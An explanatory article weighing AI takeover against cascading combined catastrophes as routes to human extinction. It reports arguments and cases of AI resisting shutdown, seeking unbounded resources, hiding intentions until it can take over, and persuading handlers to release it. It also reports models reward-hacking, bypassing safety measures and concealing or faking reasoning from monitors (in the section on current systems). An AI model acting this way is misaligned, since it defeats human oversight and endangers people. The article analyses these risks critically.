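# Whether AI alone or a combination of catastrophes is the likelier route to human extinction

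## What counts as extinction, and what counts as its cause

Human extinction is the end of the human species. For nearly all of human history, only natural events, such as a very large asteroid impact, could have caused it. Nuclear weapons changed that in the twentieth century, and researchers now also study other dangers that people have created or might create: engineered diseases, climate change, pollution, the exhaustion of resources and artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about which of these dangers is most likely to cause extinction and whether any of them would.

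Some writers think a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could kill everyone quickly without any other disaster. Others expect that extinction, if it happens, will result from several dangers that together bring down civilisation. A third group thinks AI matters mainly because it makes other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon. Sceptics doubt that any route would kill everyone.

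People in this disagreement differ partly about the facts and partly about what the words mean. They may give very different odds for "the end of humanity" because they have different outcomes in mind, and they may blame different causes while describing the same chain of events.

### Four outcomes

Extinction in the strict sense is the death of all humans. The term also covers the death of so many that the species cannot recover, because a few scattered survivors who cannot find one another or raise children will eventually die out too.

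Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential that some people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of such losses. A nuclear war or a pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, without advanced civilisation ever returning. A totalitarian government could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support.

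Human extinction can also occur without an existential catastrophe. Greaves, a philosopher, points out that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She adds that if other intelligent and sentient beings, including AI, replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Many people would disagree, but on her account an AI that killed everyone and then built a flourishing society of its own would have caused human extinction but perhaps not an existential catastrophe.

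A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that need not threaten extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) about threats to humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in world population below 5,000. Losing 10% in five years would be severe by historical standards. The Black Death and the armies of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. Even so, a 10% loss would be far from extinction, since more than 7 billion people would still be alive.

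Societal collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and supply systems over a wide area, with survivors. It need not involve mass death. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) defines the collapse of civilisation as a large loss of a population's cultural and technological development, with or without a large fall in its size.

Writers do not keep to these meanings. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, gathered 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and note that definitions of both vary. They had to exclude groups of papers that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient. Baum, for example, defines a global catastrophe by its effect on the very long-term future of civilisation, without specifying a death toll. His definition might exclude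 a war that killed a tenth of humanity if recovery was quick, though such a war would meet the tournament's test. It might also include a permanent collapse that killed few people, which the tournament's test would exclude.

Risk estimates depend heavily on whether the outcome is extinction or catastrophe. Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, gave the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, while the superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. The groups therefore differ sixfold about extinction but only about twofold about catastrophe, so either comparison alone would give the wrong idea of how far apart they are.

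The Astral Codex Ten post makes the same mistake. It compares the tournament's extinction forecasts with a figure of about 16% from the philosopher Toby Ord, which it calls a chance of extinction. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people would survive. Those outcomes explain some of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

### How many people a single disaster would have to kill

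The world has about 8.2 billion people. A single disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of them to leave 5,000 alive, or one survivor for every 1.64 million people now living.

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. Even one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,200, still above the threshold for extinction. A study that projects billions of deaths from some danger therefore describes a terrible disaster, but one far short of extinction.

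The last fraction of a per cent of people would also be the hardest to reach, whereas average death rates come mostly from people in cities and on connected continents. Astral Codex Ten mentions people in bunkers, people on remote islands and uncontacted tribes in the Amazon. It suggests that the forecasters may have rated AI the likeliest cause of extinction because an AI, unlike a virus or a cloud of smoke, could deliberately hunt survivors down.

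The organisers of a forecasting contest need a threshold that everyone can apply, but 5,000 people, about the summer population of Antarctica's research stations, has no special biological significance. This threshold would class 4,000 healthy people on one fertile island as extinct, though they might well recover, and 6,000 people scattered across the planet in ones and twos as survivors. For most purposes the exact number hardly matters, because a single disaster would have to kill more than 99.999% of humanity even if the threshold were 500 or 50,000. Several disasters in sequence could each kill a smaller share.

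### Sufficient causes and contributing factors

Suppose a car goes over a cliff. The fall would wreck it whatever the state of its tyres, so the fall is a sufficient cause, meaning one that brings about the result without help from another cause. Worn tyres are a contributing factor, because they don't wreck a car by themselves but do raise the chance of a wreck on a wet bend. Worn tyres, rain and speed may be enough together even though none is enough alone. Worn tyres may also be the reason the car went over the cliff, in which case someone who blames the fall and someone who blames the tyres are both right.

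People who think a misaligned AI could kill everyone unaided are claiming that AI could be a sufficient cause of extinction. People who expect a combination of dangers to cause extinction are claiming that contributing factors can together be sufficient. The view that AI mainly worsens other dangers requires only the weaker claim that AI is a contributing factor, and it leaves open what else would be needed to cause extinction.

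Whether an event is enough to cause extinction depends partly on the state of the world when it happens. Risk researchers separate the hazard (the source of the danger) from exposure (who is in its way) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). Baum applies these distinctions to natural hazards and finds that only one, the explosion of a nearby star, would kill everyone today regardless of what people did. He cites an estimate that the chance of an explosion that threatens Earth is about 3 in a billion per year. For every other natural hazard, including large asteroids and volcanic eruptions, the outcome would depend at least partly on food stores, power supplies, warning systems and how people responded.

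A definition of "cause" can include too much. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people meet and which children they have, and a century later someone born as a result founds a permanent world dictatorship. In a literal sense, the kind act caused the catastrophe. One remedy she considers is to require that the chain of causes be predictable, or that it would still hold if things had begun slightly differently. Similarly, a contributing factor in the useful sense should raise the chance of extinction in a way that someone could have foreseen.

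Speed is a separate question from the number of causes, and disasters of all four kinds are easy to describe:

| | One cause | Several causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work) kills everyone within weeks | The two sides in a world war use nuclear and biological weapons in the same month |
| **Slow** | The Sun grows gradually hotter until, in roughly a billion years, the Earth is uninhabitable | Warming, soil loss and repeated wars weaken states over a century, until a pandemic kills those who remain |

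How many causes an extinction has and how quickly it happens are separate questions, though debates tend to conflate them. In these debates, AI represents the decisive pathway, a single abrupt and overwhelming event, while environmental decline represents the accumulative pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock brings it down. But a single cause can also work slowly, as a human-made pollutant would if it were strong enough to cause extinction by cutting fertility a little further in each generation. Several causes can also strike almost at once, sometimes because one sets off another. Baum describes a "double catastrophe" in which a pandemic stops the flights that governments have been using to spray cooling particles into the upper atmosphere, and temperatures rise rapidly while people are still dying of the disease.

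Some definitions settle part of the dispute in advance. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025), the research literature requires a single decisive event, several simultaneous events or one chain of events, and a multitude of small independent events does not qualify. But the harms that worry writers on slow collapse feed one another, as when drought raises food prices and high prices bring down a government, and this looks more like a chain than a set of independent events. Jehn and colleagues report that early researchers assessed hazards one by one, but that later critics found this too simple and turned to systemic risk, which arises when connections between parts of the global system let one failure spread to others.

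### The natural baseline

Natural extinction is the only part of this subject with a long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the natural risk from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten.

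The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years. By the same one-in-ten standard, its survival implies a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This limit deserves only modest confidence, because it treats the survival of the whole lineage as evidence about a single species. Other evidence fits it reasonably well. Fossils suggest that a typical species in the human family lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, and the 18 known mass extinctions of the past 541 million years average one every 30 million years.

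A species' record of survival may understate its risk of extinction, because only a species that has survived, however luckily, can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of such research. If that ability arises by one chance step, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step, because most survivors in a very dangerous world would have developed the ability quickly and so have short histories. The limits fail only if early development was almost impossible. The researchers consider this implausible, and note that some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

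Baum has a different and better objection. The record describes small bands of foragers, whereas civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and a civilisation that depends on power grids and worldwide supply chains is far younger. A strong solar storm, harmless to foragers, could now knock out electricity across continents. In 1967 a solar storm disturbed American missile-warning radars, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming ahead of an attack. Seven times between 1990 and 2018, an object from space struck the Earth's atmosphere or surface and prompted some kind of military reaction. The kind of disease that once died out in an isolated valley, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by plane.

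This weakens the baseline a great deal for societal collapse, because we cannot learn from two million years without a power grid how a society fares when it loses one. It weakens the baseline less for extinction. Baum himself presumes that natural hazards are more likely to cause collapse than extinction, though he does not put a figure on either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already conceded that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They calculated that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the stricter limit, so nearly all of the danger would come from those conditions.

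The baseline and the objection to it both direct attention to human-made dangers, and the debate over routes to extinction is almost entirely about these. Our record of surviving them is far too short to be reassuring. Baum uses a simple formula to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. Applied to 200,000 years of human survival, it gives a yearly extinction risk of about 2 in a million. Applied to the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper, it gives about 4 in 1,000. The second figure is high because 77 years is too short to rule out much, so it isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make another rough comparison, using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, as they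 assume for illustration, the risk in that single year was more than 250 times their 1-in-870,000 limit.

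## The case that one misaligned AI could end humanity quickly

In papers from 2003 and 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case that misaligned AI alone could cause human extinction. The best-known version today is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

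The argument has six steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It has goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Whatever those goals are, it can pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody can shut it down.
4. Its goals are unbounded: it never reaches a point where it has enough, so it always has a use for more.
5. Humans are in the way. They might interfere, and they live on land, energy and materials that the AI could use.
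6. The AI can overcome them, and does so before anyone corrects the mistake.

If each step had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 53% chance. In *The Problem* (2025), a long statement of the case, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. If the argument is divided into these steps, they must be about 98% sure of each one. MIRI would probably object to this division because it thinks many different routes lead to extinction, so a flaw in one scenario wouldn't save us.

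### Intelligence and goals

Supporters see no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. MIRI points to the game of Go, in which computers went within a year from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A company that wants a bigger AI can buy more hardware, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be.

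Games make computers look more capable than they are, because a program can play millions of them and the result is always clear. Computers have since made similar progress in mathematical proofs, which they can also check. Success in running a company or fighting a war is harder to score.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or see that killing people is wrong. Under his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for a bad goal as for a good one. He allows for small exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with a strong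 desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. People who believe in objective moral truths can also accept the thesis, provided that a brilliant planner could fail to grasp those truths.

The thesis is only about what is possible, and an AI that cares about people is as possible as one that counts grains of sand. Supporters therefore need a separate reason to expect bad goals. MIRI argues that developers train an AI rather than writing goals into it. They adjust a large network until its outputs score well, and an AI could score well while pursuing something they did not intend. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

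The analogy shows that training can miss its target, but not by how much. Most people still eat well enough to live and raise children. AI Impacts, a research project, similarly objects that the argument as a whole depends on quantities that logic alone can't supply, such as how far an AI's goals differ from ours, how much smarter it is and how easily it could cause destruction.

### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

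Bostrom's other main idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different goals and in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

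An AI can have a reason to survive without fearing death. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, it will fail if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. MIRI compares a person who gets in its way to a wall, because both are obstacles to the goal.

Popular versions of the thesis often omit Bostrom's conditions. An agent might change its own goals if that made its promises more believable to others. It might not gather resources if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, or if equally powerful rivals already held them. The thesis is strongest for a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which is one reason the argument relies on one AI getting a long way ahead.

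Giving an AI a modest goal may not limit the resources it seeks. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After it has made them, there is still a small chance, *p*, that it has miscounted. One inspection might cut that chance to *p*/2 and the next to *p*/4, but it would never reach zero. An AI that values only the probability of success would keep inspecting, and keep acquiring equipment to do so, as long as this didn't lower that probability. But if it also puts even a slight value on leaving resources alone, the benefit of another inspection eventually becomes too small to justify the resources it would use. Whether an AI would seek resources without limit therefore depends on everything it values, not just on the size of its task.

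Wanting resources is also not enough reason to kill everyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which supports the view, concedes that the case depends on a wide variety of goals leading to strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. MIRI offers several reasons to think they would. Air, water, sunlight and even human bodies contain matter or energy that an AI could use, and people could threaten it, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals.

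Some economists' reasoning suggests that an AI might trade with humans rather than kill them, since even a much more productive partner can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people did not go on trading with horses after they had cars, but turned surplus horses into glue. *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. This last claim matters a great deal, because if sparing humanity took only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, a weak preference for our survival might be enough to save us.

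### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

In the most famous illustration, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a superintelligence has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it might run a factory very well. But another paperclip is always better, so it has no reason to stop when the warehouses are full. If people switched it off or changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it resists both. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

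Nobody expects a company to build this machine on purpose. The silly goal illustrates that an AI could end humanity without hating humans.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, probably came up with a similar story. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a version in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Kasirzadeh treats both stories as examples of the decisive pathway. *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, a short reference entry, describes a version in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

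Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a finite goal, because one proof is enough. The search is dangerous because an AI given this goal can't know in advance how much computing the proof will take, so more hardware always improves its chances. If no proof existed, the AI would never finish.

In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no AI catastrophe followed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced the proof on 20 November, after working on it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof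 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof evidently didn't require a planet's worth of computers, so the story is wrong if taken literally. The proof is much weaker evidence against the reasoning behind the story, because the conditions that would supposedly lead to disaster were missing. Claude was not a superintelligence, a person was directing the work, and there is no sign that Claude valued the proof above everything else. Still, anyone who believed that such mathematical ability would bring a drive to seize resources now has a reason to reconsider.

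Yudkowsky drew a more alarming lesson. Williams quotes him calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign people had named in advance. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people were wondering whether advanced superintelligence had begun.

The proof came surprisingly early. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The result makes it easier to believe that AI will surpass the best humans in other fields, and sooner than experts expect, but it is little evidence of what such an AI would try to do. Williams also suggests that the skill may not generalise far,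 so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A few weeks before the proof, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) had warned against mistaking exceptional performance on a cognitive task for evidence of a complete pathway to extinction.

### How fast it would happen, and whether anyone could try again

Supporters of the argument expect AI to advance quickly once it reaches roughly the human level. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the step to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Software is easy to copy, so one AI that could do research might soon become thousands. The copies could improve their own program, and the improved program could then make further improvements faster. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed, so that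 each does almost 200 years of thinking every week.

Speed matters because engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse. MIRI argues that the first serious failure with a superintelligence could be the last. It also argues that developers can't rule out such a failure by testing, because an AI that has no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does. An AI with bad goals and some foresight would behave well until it had an opportunity to take over. Testing it would be like giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

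This makes the theory hard to test, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour may only mean that the AI is waiting. The 80,000 Hours reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The theory could still be true, and parts of it can be checked. For example, it implies that models will get better at deceiving their evaluators, which developers can look for now.

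People who expect slower progress think there will be time to find and correct mistakes. They expect a weaker misaligned AI to cause a smaller disaster first, and governments and companies to react. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book judges their thesis unproven, partly because they do not settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The review also considers it an open question how hard it is to align an AI with the goals its makers intend, and whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity.

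Experience so far partly supports both sides of the debate over a fast takeoff. AI has overtaken people in one field after another, years apart, rather than going from human level to superintelligence in days, and its abilities are still uneven. Within a single field, however, the change can be abrupt. Williams notes that an AI first solved a somewhat famous mathematical problem exactly six months before Alpöge announced his proof of the most famous one. If AI research went the same way, the people who expect a fast takeoff would look right. Proving theorems somewhat resembles the mathematics that makes AI models more capable, but nobody knows whether the resemblance is close enough for AI research to advance as abruptly.

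The danger would remain even if AI progressed slowly. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in an academic review, treat rapid progress and power-seeking as separate arguments, and an AI could seek power after decades of gradual improvement. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. It suggests we would worry about a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring us down over the internet. Slow progress would, however, give people more chances to notice a problem and make it less likely that one AI ends up without rivals, the situation in which Bostrom's claims about unlimited resources are strongest.

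### How an AI differs from a bomb or a germ

MIRI argues that superintelligence would be new because it would be an adversary in its own right, whereas earlier weapons gave power to whoever built them. Unlike a bomb or a virus, it could notice that one plan had failed and try another. Stockfish, a leading chess program, changes its plans at once if its opponent blocks them, without any ill feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict with superintelligence to be as one-sided as a chess match against such a program. MIRI adds that the AI would conceal its intentions and could prepare many attacks at once, only one of which would have to work.

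An intelligent enemy could also search for the last survivors. It might not need to, because MIRI suggests that an AI rapidly building self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone.

A few thousand survivors may pose no threat to the AI, so it would need a reason to hunt them down. The fear that they might one day build a rival AI could be enough. Overheating the planet could kill them even if the AI had no interest in them, but it would require an industrial expansion far beyond anything in history.

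The comparison with chess favours the AI, because both players see the whole board, start with equal forces and can carry out a move instantly. An AI would start with few physical means of its own and would have to wait for experiments, deliveries and construction. MIRI accepts part of this, saying that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not make shopping 100 times quicker.

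Physical tests can severely limit how much faster thinking speeds up a project. If a weapons project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on physical tests, making the thinking 10,000 times faster while the tests take as long as before would make the whole project only about ten times faster. A ten-year project would still take about a year, which might be long enough for someone to notice. MIRI replies that a fast thinker would cut down on the tests. Designers of space probes already plan carefully and run simulations because real trials are slow and expensive. An AI might also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and multiply much faster than anything on a human scale. How much this would help depends on the means the AI chose, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined case by case.

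### What current systems do

Today's AI models answer questions and write programs, and they usually stop when the job is done, so they do not look much like the paperclip maximiser. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could help a system complete its task, but they deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. Whether an AI does so depends on the system and the constraints on it.

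MIRI thinks that persistence comes with competence. To finish a long project, an AI has to keep working around unexpected obstacles, and customers want to pay for AIs that can do this. MIRI's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which did more long-term planning than earlier models and also acted more tenaciously. That seems right, but an AI can be persistent at a task without having an unbounded goal, just as a good engineer can work relentlessly on a fault in a bridge and still go home at the weekend.

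There is better evidence that models pursue aims their makers did not intend. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said advances in reasoning had made the strongest internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests during training. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating for the reward, and some bypass safety measures if this raises their score. Mills also says unreleased models caused some serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

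Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this kind of behaviour. Mills reports that this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models show less of their work, and some have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version that would satisfy the people monitoring them. MIRI described a cruder case from January 2024, in which an AI kept secret instructions from its evaluators and made incompetent calculations about when to lie. Anthropic's researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment showed that a model could deceive but not that it would start to do so by itself. The behaviour Mills describes is more worrying because it seems to have come from ordinary training.

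The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figures for how often models do these things. But the reports fit two of the argument's predictions, that training would produce unintended aims and that models would become better at hiding them. They give much less support to the claim that such aims are unbounded. Cheating on a test shows that a model will break rules for a score, but it is little evidence that the model would take over a power station for one.

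The reports are also somewhat reassuring for people who expect gradual progress, because staff noticed the problem while the models were still less capable than people in many fields. But staff may not always catch such problems. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safety methods would stop working.

Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. People also debate whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that this would not make a model safe. The argument for a decisive AI catastrophe implies the same, because a misaligned superintelligence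 inside a company would already have powerful computers to run on and employees to talk to. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that even one confined to an isolated machine with a text screen might persuade its handlers to let it out.

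## The case that combined risks and slow collapse are the main route

Many people who study climate, food and war think that extinction, if it happens, is more likely to come from a combination of dangers, none of which could cause it alone, than from a single cause such as the superintelligence that MIRI fears. Each disaster would kill people and leave the survivors less able to cope with the next one. A war, for example, might leave countries without the hospitals and laboratories to fight a pandemic, and the pandemic might leave too few people to bring in the harvest.

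One reason to hold this view is that few single disasters could kill everyone. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of published lists of catastrophes, cites Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, an extinction risk researcher who expects most catastrophes to leave survivors somewhere. If a supervolcano cooled the planet, for example, Australia might still be fairly habitable. He worries more that power, food supply and other critical systems could fail one after another, because the chaos would leave people less able to withstand further catastrophes.

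### Who predicts extinction

Most writers on combined risks warn of collapse and say little about extinction, but Julian Cribb, an Australian science writer with six books on the subject, warns of both. Cribb (2021) argued that humanity was rapidly approaching the point where it could bring down civilisation and "quite possibly, eliminate our species". In an article for Cambridge University Press about his book *How to Fix a Broken Planet*, he describes ten catastrophic risks, driven by overpopulation, overconsumption and pollution. He says nobody can solve them one by one because they all interact, but he thinks people have the brains and technology to solve all ten.

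In October 2026 Cribb found support in a report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* on threats to health. In *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, Cribb (2026) wrote that the commission had identified 17 threats and warned that they would magnify one another. He reported that it thought two of them, nuclear war and malicious AI, could end humanity before 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, also reported that two had "extinction potential".

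This is weaker support for Cribb's view than it looks. Some people think either of the commission's two candidates could cause extinction alone, although its AI scenarios include people using AI to design new diseases. Cribb's figures for the other threats are far below extinction level. The commission expects conventional wars to kill 81 million people by 2100, about 1% of the present population. It also expects the world's population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064 and most people to live longer.

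The commission's study seems to repeat earlier forecasts, although Cribb calls it the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century. The passages he quotes rely on superforecasters for the claim about extinction potential, and the commission's threshold of 5,000 survivors is the one the forecasting tournament used. The study should therefore not count as a second, independent source for those forecasts.

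Cribb also accepts that AI alone might cause human extinction. A week later, in *How AI thinks it might end humans*, he argued, much as MIRI does, that an AI would probably consider only what it needed to reach its goal, and that "if humans are in the way, bad luck".

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that has published reports on these dangers since 2012, is more cautious. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that can threaten the lives of "a large part of humanity" across several continents, a threshold far below extinction. The report covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids. In its chapter on the Earth system, Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström warn that human activity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which scientists think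 it is safe to operate. They also write that the Earth remains significantly resilient and could return to safe limits by mid-century or later.

Cribb interprets the same report much more pessimistically. In *The greatest danger is not war*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he concludes that "we are already building an uninhabitable Earth for our children", and he leaves out the passage on resilience. He also says there is no way to prevent an asteroid impact, although the report describes how a NASA spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022. The Foundation supports his claim that the dangers are connected, but the inference that they lead to extinction is mostly his own.

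### How the damage would build up

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, gives the clearest account of how this would work. It distinguishes stresses, which build up over years or decades, from triggers, which take seconds to weeks and push a weakened system into crisis. In a forest fire, the stress is years of drought and the trigger may be lightning. Several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires for Canada's 2023 wildfire season, its worst on record, but both have always started fires, so they can't explain why that season was so much worse.

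Lawrence and colleagues list 14 worldwide stresses, including rising temperatures, political distrust, public debt and the spread of AI. Food is a good example of how a stress works. The world relies on a few species of crops and animals, intensive farming and long trade routes, which together provide plenty of cheap food in normal years. But a pest that kills one field of a crop can kill every field, and a country that specialises in other goods may not be able to feed itself if trade stops. Soil loss and debt can make the food supply more fragile for decades before anyone goes hungry.

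The initial shock might be a drought in two exporting regions at once, a war or a new disease, and nobody can predict when or where it will happen. How far the damage spreads depends on how economies are connected. Trade makes small shocks milder but can make very large ones worse. A village that trades with a hundred others can survive a bad harvest, but if all hundred get their fertiliser through the same port, closing the port hurts every one of them. In 2007, trouble in one part of the American mortgage market spread through banks that held similar investments and nearly brought down the global banking system.

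War can spread in a similar way. In a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation report, the arms-control researcher Wilfred Wan warns that nuclear forces are increasingly entangled with conventional weapons, computer networks and satellites. A technical fault or a misunderstood attack on one of these systems could therefore lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended.

The response to a shock may fail too. When food prices rise, exporting countries often keep their grain at home, which protects their own citizens but raises prices further for everyone else. Heavily indebted governments have less to spend on relief, and people who distrust the authorities may ignore their instructions. Even a successful response uses up money, stockpiles and goodwill, so a country that coped with one shock may not cope with another that arrives before it has replaced what it used.

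The collapse described so far leaves survivors. For death tolls alone to cause extinction, there would have to be an extraordinary run of disasters. Six in a row, each killing 90% of the people left, would reduce today's population to 8,200, which is still above the tournament's threshold for extinction. Crossing it would take a seventh, and the disasters would have to come too quickly for the population to grow back in between.

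Supporters therefore need to explain why the survivors would also die out. Without industrial farming, the Earth would feed far fewer people, and they might live in scattered groups with no contact. A small group can shrink further because it has too few people to farm, defend itself and raise children, well before inbreeding becomes a problem. It is hard to say whether survivors would recover instead, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

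### Polycrisis, and what happened in 2020

"Polycrisis" is a fashionable word for several global crises that become entangled, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. The crises share causes or make one another worse, rather than merely happening at the same time. For example, a drought could contribute to a bank failure by ruining farmers who owe the bank money.

Researchers who apply these ideas to global catastrophes begin with hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and then add amplification and latent risk. Amplification makes a shock far more damaging than its direct impact alone. In March 2021, a single container ship got stuck in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. A latent risk does no harm under present conditions but would under others. For example, few people now know how to farm without machinery and factory-made fertiliser, which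 matters little until the supply of both stops.

The world's economy and governments may be like a ball lying in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the bottom. Stresses make the valley shallower, until a push that was once harmless sends the ball over the ridge and down the other side, where it keeps rolling after the push ends. If this is right, a fairly small shock could end in a very large catastrophe, and a list of large shocks would leave out this risk.

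On this view, the danger comes from the incentives that lead people to create most of the commonly listed hazards, apart from natural ones such as asteroids and volcanoes. States keep nuclear weapons because their rivals have them, and companies race to build AI because they face competition and want profits. Preventing one hazard may therefore do little good if the same incentives soon produce another.

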